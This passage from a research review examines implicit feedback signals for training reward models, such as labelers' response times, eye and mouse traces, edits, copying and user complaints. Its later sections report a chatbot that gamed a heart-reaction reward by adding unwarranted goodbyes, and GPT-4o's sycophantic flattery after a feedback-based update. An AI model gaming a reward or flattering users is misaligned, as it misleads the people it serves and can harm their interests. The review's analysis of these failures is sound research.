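The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison that has a gap of zero and always comes last in the order. This pushes both gaps to be positive. If a group has only one comparison, only the second factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated labelers who worked at different speeds. Using the order of the response times raised accuracy on new pairs from 76.3% to 77.7% when a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, and from 77.7% to 82.1% when the simulation had no random noise. A rival method that assumed an exact formula linking response time to strength of preference, but ignored differences in labelers' speed, did worse than a method that used no response times. So response times can make a reward model worse if developers compare one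 labeler's times with another's.

The researchers then used MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 pairs of language-model answers judged by 227 people. Four people judged each pair, and the data include the total time each person spent on it. They sampled one judgement per pair for training, as in ordinary RLHF, and fitted reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter language model. For comparison, they also ordered the judgements by two other signals and at random. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on data outside MultiPref.

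| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Choices ordered at random | 47.7 |
| Choices ordered by response time | 47.2 |
| Choices ordered by stated strength | 53.2 |
| Choices ordered by annotator agreement | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did clearly worse than choices alone with shorter training. On held-out MultiPref pairs, response time gave 72.4% accuracy and the random order gave 72.2%, compared with 70.9% for choices alone after three passes through the data. Almost all of the small gain therefore came from the way the ranking method trains the model, probably by making it less prone to overfitting. Training on choices alone for only two passes gave 74.2%.

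To measure stated strength, the form asked labelers to mark each preference as slight or clear. Ordering by their answers scored 0.6 points higher than using choices alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The method could not make full use of the answers, because a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that the same person had labeled differently. Still, stated strength scored 6 points higher than response time on these data.

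Annotator agreement was the only signal that clearly improved on choices alone, with a gain of 3.0 points. The agreement score is the average of all four judgements of a pair, where a clear preference counts as 1, a slight one counts as 0.5, and preferences for the other answer are subtracted. If three people clearly prefer the chosen answer and one slightly prefers the other, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. With this signal, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the choices-only model's final RewardBench 2 score.

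That saving doesn't reduce the cost of labelling, because each pair needed four judgements instead of one, making the total number of judgements about 2.8 times as high. The extra judgements alone don't seem to explain the better score, since adding the same agreement information to ordinary Bradley–Terry training changed the score by half a point or less. But agreement may not measure strength of preference, because people can agree about a difference that none of them cares much about. The gain may partly come from teaching the reward model which labels are more reliable.

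The researchers suggest that response time failed because of the MultiPref form. After choosing an answer, labelers had to state the strength of their preference, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their choices. The recorded time includes all of these steps, so someone with a clear preference might even take longer because they have more to write. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no separate record of the time before the choice.

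The correlations suggest that reading time was also a large part of the problem. Within each labeler's judgements, response time had a median correlation of +0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The negative sign is expected, since faster judgements should go with stronger preferences, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened it to −0.05, so much of this small correlation came from text length, which a reward model can already work out from the answers. Response time therefore added almost no new information, although agreement among four people is an imperfect measure of how strongly one of them feels.

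A shorter form would remove the time spent on ratings and explanations but not the time spent reading. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If a close decision takes a second or two longer than an easy one, ordinary variation in reading speed will hide the difference. People also start judging before they finish reading, so there may be no separate period of deciding to measure. A labeler may settle on the first answer as soon as she finds an error in the second, or she may skim both.

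None of the other works tested real response times on chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues, who published after *ResponseRank*, say standard preference data sets for language models don't yet log response times, and recommend that developers start. *ResponseRank* tests whether information about preference strength improves a finished system, but it uses simulated robots and a driving game, with strength calculated from the true scores. The results were mostly better than with choices alone, though the differences were often within the margin of error. None of these works involved training a chatbot on response times and asking people whether they preferred it.

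In a fairer test on chatbot answers, experimenters would time labelers as they chose between answers, and only then ask on a second screen how strong the preference was. Using short answers, or having labelers press a button after reading, would reduce the effect of reading speed. The experimenters could then check whether each labeler's faster choices are the ones she calls strong, and whether response times improve the predictions of a reward model that already uses her stated strengths. If they don't, asking about strength is more useful than recording times, even though it adds a few seconds to the labeler's work.

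## Eye and mouse movements while reading

Response time is one number for a whole judgement, but eye and mouse movements can distinguish two minutes of steady reading from two minutes spent mostly on one baffling sentence. Many times a second, an eye tracker estimates where on the screen someone is looking, and a website can similarly log the mouse pointer's position. When someone compares two chatbot answers, these records show which answer they read first, whether they finished it, and which lines they went back to.

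The traces are evidence of attention, which is different from liking. A patient reading about a new medicine may linger on a sentence because it is reassuring, because it is badly written, or because it lists internal bleeding as a side effect. An eye tracker would record the same pause in each case. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention, since people can stare at a line while thinking about something else.

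Researchers use "gaze" to mean both recorded gaze, a measurement of someone's eye movements, and predicted gaze, a model's estimate, from the text alone, of how long a typical reader would look at each word. Recording is slow and expensive, so much of the work on reward models uses predicted gaze. But only recorded gaze can reveal something about a reader that isn't already in the text.

### Where people look before they choose

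*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people as they compared AI-generated images. Each person saw 60 pairs, pressed a key to choose an image from each, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. People divided their gaze about evenly between the two images until roughly the last second before choosing, when it shifted toward the image they chose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

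The last place a person looked alone predicted their choice 76% of the time. But by then the person has probably decided and is looking at the picture they are about to select, so the last look is evidence of the decision, much like the key press. Without it, the other gaze measurements predicted 68% of choices. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that people's gaze reflects their preference throughout the trial, not only at the end.

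On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. The moment of choosing could account for this whole difference. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, that image gains up to 0.3 seconds over the other in that second alone.

Predicting a choice from gaze is useful only if nobody has clicked, but predicting confidence is more interesting because a click doesn't record it. The number of times people switched their gaze between the images separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common class. The advantage over response time is smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off (0.70 against 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). People also switched more often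 per second when they were unsure, so the count doesn't only reflect longer trials. Gaze adds some information about confidence, although the experimenters got the same information directly by asking people to press one more key.

With text, people can look longer at the answer they reject. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time. Per word, the readers spent more time on rejected answers than on preferred ones, and their eyes stopped more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and slightly larger for answers on which all the readers agreed.

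The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original data set, not from these 24 readers, so the result shows only that people read answers more slowly when other people had rejected them. Clumsy or confusing writing could explain this. The preferred answers were also longer, and readers may skim long answers.

How slowly someone reads an answer and how far they get are separate measures. Someone may struggle through three lines of a muddled answer and give up, then read a clear one quickly to the end. A reward model that treats all looking as approval would wrongly count the time spent struggling with the muddled answer in its favor.

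### Predicting what chatbot users prefer

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with chatbot users in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They point out that only 1–3% of users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Mouse movements, edits, copying and follow-up messages are available for many of the others.

Their data set, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 crowdworkers. A worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, put at least three questions to one or two chatbots, and judged the answers. The website logged the position of the mouse pointer and where the worker was looking, estimated from an ordinary webcam, about ten times a second. The main results come from 695 judgements in which two answers appeared side by side.

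The researchers used the traces to calculate features such as the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 slices of the session. They gave these features, along with the lengths of the question and answers, to a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The forest predicted the workers' choices with 64.2% accuracy, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. Workers tended to prefer the answer they read further into, as one would expect if people finish answers they like.

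The 64.2% score is probably too high. Chang and colleagues split the judgements into five parts and predicted each part with a forest trained on the other four. But before splitting, they had trained a forest on all 695 judgements and kept only the 50 features it relied on most. Some of the well over 100 candidate features would match the workers' choices by chance, and because the selection used the test judgements, those chance matches would raise the score.

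Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Some of the 3.5-point difference may be genuine, because a forest learns better with fewer useless features, so the true figure is probably between the two. That would put the advantage over text between 5 and 9 points. With 695 judgements, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is nearly 4 points. Because 27 people did 80% of the tasks, the same workers probably appeared in both training and test data, so the result may not hold fully for new users.

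The text models were also weak baselines. Three of them were small and learned from only about 560 judgements at a time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, saw no examples of these workers' choices. The researchers didn't include a reward model already trained on a large set of comparisons, which is what a chatbot developer would start from. Changing the type of model may also have contributed to the gain. When the researchers gave the selected behavioural features to one of the small text models, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 59.0%, which is less than the forest achieved.

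Still, a stronger text model might not do much better here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted only 53% of the choices correctly. The workers were comparing fluent answers from capable chatbots on topics they didn't know well, so many choices may have depended on personal taste or on nothing in particular. In such cases, behaviour could provide information that text analysis can't. But part of that information may be which answer the worker read. Someone who finishes the left answer and only glances at the other will probably choose the left one even if it is worse, so their behaviour would predict the choice without revealing much about the quality of the answers.

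### Traces of the rating itself

Another concern is that the traces may include the act of rating. The rating questions were directly below the answers, and the website kept recording while workers responded to them. Features labelled "total" cover this period. Those labelled "reviewing" exclude it, but the researchers had to estimate when rating began. If a worker looks back at the answer she is about to choose, or moves the pointer across it on the way to the rating questions, the forest can predict her choice from movements that the choice itself caused.

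In the image experiment, the last look alone predicted 76% of choices, which shows how strong such a leak can be. In IFLLM, feature selection removed most of the features for the 20 time slices but kept those for the beginning and end of the session. A leak is most likely at the end, but people's behavior may also be more revealing as they finish reading, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations. A cleaner analysis would cut off every trace a few seconds before the first rating and drop the "total" features. This matters in practice because a predictor that relies on traces of the rating process won't have them when users don't rate answers.

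Mouse features were more useful than gaze features. Removing the mouse features reduced the forest's accuracy from 64.2% to 60.9%, while removing the gaze features reduced it to 62.7%. The mouse seems to have been useful largely because of scrolling. Long answers overflowed their boxes, and workers had to put the pointer inside a box to scroll it. The pointer therefore followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers but only weakly on short ones, where the forest relied more on gaze. Logging how far each user scrolled might be nearly as useful as tracking the pointer, and would also work on a phone.

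Most chatbots show one answer at a time, which makes preferences harder to predict. In the single-answer tasks, the forest's predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings from 1 to 5. It did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy against 52.4% for a text model, but this comparison used only 248 judgements.

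### Why the better predictor trained a worse model

Newly written answers have no traces to score, so Chang and colleagues used their forests to label the 695 pairs of answers. They then trained eight small language models, each with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on only the text and the labels, using a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident labels.

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each model's answers to 300 prompts before and after DPO, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain in score, with a standard error of about 0.05, and the accuracy of each source of labels.

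| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers' choices | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
| Text model | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text model with behavioural features | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Forest with gaze, no mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Forest with mouse, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The forest with both signals predicted the workers' choices best, but its labels produced only about half the gain of the mouse-only labels. The top row helps explain this. Training on the workers' own choices achieved almost nothing, even though they match the clicks perfectly, so a label that matches a click evidently doesn't always identify the better text.

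Suppose a worker slouches to the left, and the webcam software records her gaze too far left all session. If she also happens to choose the left answer more often than the right, gaze data will help predict her clicks, but the resulting labels will train the language model to imitate answers because of where they were on her screen. A predictor without gaze would predict fewer of her clicks correctly but give better labels. Similarly, if she reads one answer closely, ignores the other, and then clicks carelessly, the mouse-only forest may predict the answer she read instead of the one she clicked, and that may be the more useful label.

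Chang and colleagues suggest that the forest with both signals fitted noise in the webcam data, and that this hurt it most on longer answers. Their breakdown by length fits this reasonably well. The two forests produced nearly equal gains on short answers (0.22 with mouse only and 0.20 with both), but the mouse-only forest produced larger gains on medium answers (0.39 against 0.13) and long ones (0.43 against 0.23). They also suggest that the workers' choices did badly because a click comes with no measure of confidence, so those labels had to go through an ordinary version of DPO. The top row of the table is therefore not quite comparable with the rest.

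The gap between the two forests may also be partly chance. Mouse-only labels did better for five of the eight language models and worse for three, and nearly three quarters of the overall gap came from two models, OLMo2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. A second training run might give a different result. The advantage of mouse-only labels over text labels is firmer because it is larger and appeared in six of the eight models. AI judges often favour longer answers, but models trained on the mouse-only labels wrote answers about 11% shorter than before DPO, so length doesn't explain this advantage.

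The researchers also ran a small check with people, since GPT-4.1-mini's opinion is not a human preference. Two crowdworkers judged each answer by one model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 30 prompts, and had to look up one factual claim from the answer first. In direct comparisons with the same model before DPO, the version trained with mouse and gaze won 50% of the time and lost 37%, while the version trained with the text model's labels won 29% and lost 48%. People found the mouse-and-gaze version's answers more relevant and more factual but slightly less informative. Only the gains in relevance and overall quality were statistically significant.

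This is better evidence than anything available for response times, because people judged text from a finished model. But each version received only about 60 judgements, and the workers agreed with each other weakly. The check also left out the mouse-only version, which had the largest gain. For this model, GPT-4.1-mini had scored the text labels above mouse and gaze across the full 300 prompts, with gains of 0.54 and 0.38 respectively, so the AI judge's ranking differed from the people's. Two of the published tables also give different overall human scores for the text version, a loss of 0.05 in one and 0.41 in the other. The larger number is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the score for direct comparisons.

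### Gaze predicted from the text

Predicted gaze avoids webcams, laboratories and the privacy problems that come with them. It has a built-in limit, though. Let x be a prompt and an answer, and let g be the reading times that a model predicts from x. Anyone who has x can calculate g, so

P(preference given x and g) = P(preference given x)

An ideal reward model would therefore gain nothing from g, but a real one might benefit, because it has to learn which parts of a text matter from a limited number of comparisons. Predicted gaze can point it towards the words people tend to spend time on. But the predictions are the same for every reader, so they can't show that a particular reader was confused or stopped halfway.

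*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduces GazeReward, a method based on this idea. A small model trained on recordings of people reading ordinary texts predicts measures such as total reading time for each word. Another small network converts these predictions into the same form as the reward model's word inputs and adds them to the input. The rest of the training is the standard Bradley–Terry method. The researchers tested GazeReward with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three, using the best version of the method for each.

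| Test data | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5–66.3% | 70.2–71.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3–54.7% | 58.7–62.4% |
| RewardBench | 41.2–50.9% | 58.4–60.5% |

Every version of the method beat its text-only baseline, so the effect seems real for these models. But the baselines were poor. Two of the three text-only models did worse on RewardBench than guessing, which would get about half of the pairs right. The extra network may have helped regardless of what numbers went into it. One could test this by feeding in scrambled reading times, or just the length of each word, which is a fair predictor of how long people look at it.

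A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, has since refined the method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that readers take in letters on both sides of the point where they are looking. In English, this region extends about 3–4 letters to the left and 14–15 to the right. The researchers therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. (Strictly, the units are tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.) A neighbour at distance d gets a weight of

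exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where training sets one value of σ for the left side and another for the right. In one setting, the average values were 0.80 and 3.47. Relative to the word itself, the word before it then gets a weight of 46%, the word after it 96%, and the fourth word after it still gets 51%.

With this change, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68.4% to 74.7% for one model and from 69.2% to 74.8% for another. On HelpSteer2 it rose from 59.5% to 62.6%, and on UltraFeedback, another preference data set, from 65.7% to 74.2%. These gains are over the original GazeReward method, not a text-only model. They don't depend much on imitating the human eye. A version that spread reading times equally to the left and right reached 74.2% on OASST1, close to the best result of 74.8%, and on HelpSteer2 the fitted spread was wider on the left, the opposite of human reading. The original method's results varied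 erratically from one training run to the next, and smoothing made them much steadier, which may be most of the benefit.

Neither team trained a language model with its reward model. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) did so in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, also using predicted gaze. They tried two methods. The first uses a GazeReward-style reward model. The second leaves the reward model unchanged but divides its score among the words of an answer, giving each word a share proportional to exp(t), where t is its predicted reading time. If an answer has a score of 10 and three words with reading times of 0, 1 and 2, the words receive about 0.9, 2.4 and 6.7. This gives the language model more specific guidance than a single score for the whole answer.

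Both methods made training about 1.5 to 2 times faster. With one language model, training levelled off after 22–28 steps instead of 41, and with another after 29–31 instead of 53. Final quality, scored by a separate reward model rather than by people, was slightly higher than the baseline for the first model and slightly lower for the second, but all the differences were within the variation between runs. Galliamov and colleagues present the result mainly as a way to reduce computation. Gaze data may not be necessary for this, because earlier researchers had also sped up training by dividing the score according to the reward model's own internal weighting of the words.

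These results are what one would expect from a signal that helps a model learn but contains no new information. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) used both recorded and predicted gaze and reports gains in judging whether sentences are grammatical. That task is narrower than choosing between chatbot answers, and readers mostly agree on it.

For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the gaze of 24 participants reading chatbot answers, then ran a gaze predictor on the same texts. Across all the answers, predicted total reading time separated rejected from preferred answers less clearly than recorded time did, and the predicted number of stops on each word didn't separate them at all. On the answers where readers all agreed, only the recorded differences were statistically significant.

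The predictor had been trained on about 800 sentences that people read in other experiments, where they didn't have to choose between answers. The researchers suggest retraining such predictors on recordings like theirs. A retrained predictor still couldn't detect that a particular reader was confused, but it could learn which passages tend to slow people down when they are judging an answer. Recordings from a few hundred readers might then improve a reward model without any further eye tracking. The recordings so far cover only 24 readers, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

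## What users do with an answer and what they would endorse

After reading an answer, people usually copy it into an email, rewrite part of it, ask for another version, complain, or close the window. Chatbot companies can log all of this without a webcam or a paid labeler. These records also come from people who asked their own questions and are affected by the answers, whereas labelers mostly judge answers to other people's questions.

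*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that the 1–3% of users who press the feedback buttons often hold extreme opinions. Other traces of what users do with an answer are far more common, but each has more than one possible explanation.

| Trace | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer | It was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Editing it | Part of it was wrong | The user's plans have changed |
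| Regenerating it | It was poor | The user is curious about alternatives |
| Rephrasing the request | The chatbot misunderstood | The user now has a clearer idea of the task |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Returning | The user was satisfied | Habit, or the problem came back |

Users' follow-up messages are easier to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated these messages in about 110 conversations. Some users rephrased their request, while others pointed out an error, with or without a correction, or asked for something missing. Feedback of this kind appeared in more than half of the later messages, and praise was rare. Someone who types "that's wrong" is deliberately judging the answer, so this feedback is really explicit, though researchers usually call it implicit because nobody filled in a form.

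### Turning traces into training data

An edit shows both the text a user rejected and the text they wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues used this in an early method for writing assistants (*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, 2024). When a user changes a draft substantially, a language model compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference that might explain the change, such as "bullet points". The method stores the description with a record of the document. For each new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The language model itself doesn't change, and users can read and correct the descriptions.

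Across 200 documents, the method reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. However, the "user" was GPT-4, which the researchers had told what to prefer, and it edited a draft only if the draft broke those instructions. Real users also correct facts, change their minds and leave small faults uncorrected. In a small test with people, a majority of seven evaluators preferred the method's summaries to those of the best rival in 73% of 15 pairs. Three people also edited some of its summaries and left 60% of them unchanged, but they too were following preferences assigned by the researchers.

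Copying is easy to log, but many satisfied users never copy anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have liked it but not acted, disliked it but been willing to copy a good one, or disliked it and been unwilling to copy any answer.

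Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate y, the probability that a user likes an answer, and another to estimate t, the probability that the user is inclined to copy if satisfied. The probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is then

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose y, the probability that a user likes an answer, is 0.8 for both a factual answer and a reply in a casual chat. Satisfied users copy the factual answer 90% of the time and the chat reply 5% of the time. If a user doesn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it is 29% for the factual answer and 79% for the chat reply. Treating a missing copy as a dislike would therefore usually be right for the factual answer but wrong for the chat reply. ImplicitRM instead uses these probabilities to count each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, then updates both models and repeats.

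On three data sets, ImplicitRM's predictions accounted for 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in preferences. A method that treated every uncopied answer as disliked accounted for 12%, 15% and 55%, and the best rival methods came within 3 to 5 percentage points of ImplicitRM. The researchers used explicit ratings to simulate which of the well-rated answers people would copy, rather than observing real users, so the results show only that ImplicitRM works when copying follows the pattern it assumes.

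Copy rates also measure only the product of y and t. A 40% copy rate could mean that 80% of users like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 40% like it and all of them copy it. The Bradley–Terry model has the same difficulty separating strength of preference from consistency. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these hidden probabilities are correct. A company could calibrate the estimates with explicit feedback by asking a sample of users whether they liked the answer.

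DRIFT starts from complaints instead. Its main data set contains about 89,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, of which GPT-4 labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. DRIFT treats the answer that drew the complaint as the loser of a pair. The model being trained writes the winner, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes the winners for the next round.

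After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Longer answers seem to explain much of that second gain, since the length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. A preliminary round of training on 491 conversations in which a revised answer had satisfied the user had already raised the corrected rate to 42.1%.

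DRIFT doesn't check whether the new answer is better than the one it replaces. The rejected answers came from ChatGPT and the chosen ones from the model being trained, so DPO may teach the model to avoid ChatGPT's style as well as its mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't ask any users to compare the finished models.

### Are actions better evidence than words?

People who favour behavioural data often argue that it shows what users really want. Actions take more time or effort than words, so people are less likely to work for something they don't want than to say something they don't mean. If a lawyer praises a chatbot's drafts but rewrites every one, her editing is better evidence of what she wants than her praise. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences".

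The argument works best for edits. Someone who spends ten minutes rewriting a letter presumably thought the improvement was worth ten minutes. But someone who leaves a letter alone may still think it has faults that aren't worth the effort of fixing.

Many of the actions that companies log take much less effort than editing. Tapping a heart, for example, takes no more effort than typing "thanks". Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that subscribers have already paid, so each extra prompt feels free, which encourages them to prompt quickly instead of thinking about what help they need. What users say can also be reliable. A user who tells a chatbot that the dates are wrong wants the right dates and has nothing to gain by lying.

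Even an action that takes effort can be uninformative if it's a habit. If a man pastes every answer into his notes, good or bad, comparing his behaviour with his usual pattern would reveal the habit, but not his opinion of any particular answer.

Users may also act on an answer because they mistakenly believe it is right. If a student copies a wrong proof, the copying is evidence that the student believed the proof, not that the proof was good. Jo and colleagues describe a related problem that they call false satisfaction, where an interaction feels successful at the time but works against the user's longer-term goals. For example, a student asks for the solutions to a problem set, copies them and leaves content without learning the material. The log would look the same if the solutions had been what the student needed.

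Jo and colleagues argue that users often work out what they want while using a chatbot, and that a polished first draft can anchor their thinking. A user may then accept the draft partly because it stopped them from considering alternatives. They support this with illustrative cases and earlier research on behaviour, which make it plausible but don't show how often it happens.

Interface design also affects what users do. A company that hides its "regenerate" button will record fewer regenerations even if the answers are no better. This makes logs from two versions of an app hard to compare unless the company knows what else it changed.

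Temptation is a more basic challenge, because a tempted user may fully understand her options and still act against her own judgement. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models such a user as two decision-makers, a deliberate one who decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive one who determines how long she stays. The algorithm recommends the items with the longest predicted engagement.

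In Shirali's example, someone wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. If she plays the singer's songs whenever they come up, the algorithm will keep recommending them. To change its behaviour, she has to skip songs she would enjoy now in return for better recommendations later. Suppose the calm music is worth r(calm) to her and the singer's songs are worth r(singer). When other listeners' tastes dominate the recommendations, this sacrifice is worthwhile only if she looks further ahead than

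r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

interactions. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer's songs are worth 8, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If the songs are worth 9, the threshold is 10. A less patient listener gives in, and the algorithm records long, apparently happy sessions.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and whose only use is to show that the listener doesn't want this kind of music. If she listens to the singer's songs for twice as long as calm music, and the effort of pressing the button is set at 1, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she no longer has to express her whole preference through what she consumes. The result is mathematical, and it assumes that listeners know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how they behave. It supports only part of the case for using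 behaviour as feedback. Requiring a little effort does make a signal useful here, but that signal is a deliberate complaint, and time spent listening is still misleading.

### Training on a sign of approval

These problems matter more once developers train a system to produce the behaviour they measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one.

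The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of first-day messages with hearts, a user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that better answers caused users to give hearts or to stay, since people who already enjoy talking to chatbots might be more likely to do both.

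Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get hearts. Its average score predicted how many hearts a new chatbot would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with separate rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

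| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes show how optimisation can go wrong. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. If the four were about equally helpful, one with a warm goodbye could score highest, and goodbyes became more common. In the old logs, a goodbye had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, but the trained chatbot could say goodbye even when the conversation had not gone well.

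The chatbot version with the heaviest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues reported visible "reward hacking", where a model exploits a measure without doing what it stands for, only in the version with the heaviest weight. But "bye" also became nearly three times as common in the version with the lighter weight.

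Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks because the researchers calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent. They had randomly assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can supply many hearts. A bigger limitation is that the live test measured success by the same hearts that training rewarded. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the experiment didn't establish whether people in those conversations were better off.

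OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

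Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone. None explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

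This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. The ratings may well have been sincere. A user who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant can honestly press thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan. A rating records how the answer seemed at the time, and OpenAI had no later rating to compare it with.

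OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That addresses the right problem, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model than heart reactions. Staying is also ambiguous, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Asking users some weeks later how the advice turned out would be slower but more direct.

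### What words can record

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a dismissal letter and sends it unchanged. Judging by his behaviour, the letter was a complete success. In words, he could add that he chose it because it was legally careful, that he would accept such a cold tone for theft but not for lateness, or that by the next morning he regretted sending it. He could also say that it was unfair to the employee, whose actions won't appear in the chatbot's logs because she never used it.

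Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether written complaints contain information that a capable model can't work out for itself. They asked language models to improve faulty answers, with and without a complaint to guide them. In 2,000 cases, they had planted the fault, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another 1,000 cases used complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revised answer fixed the problem, according to an AI judge.

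| Faulty answers | Model making the revision | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted faults are convincing, since the researchers knew what was wrong and the judge agreed closely with human checks. The results for real complaints are less convincing, because the judge's agreement with people was only slight to fair and "fixed" meant that the revision did what the user had asked. A revision that followed a mistaken complaint could therefore count as fixed.

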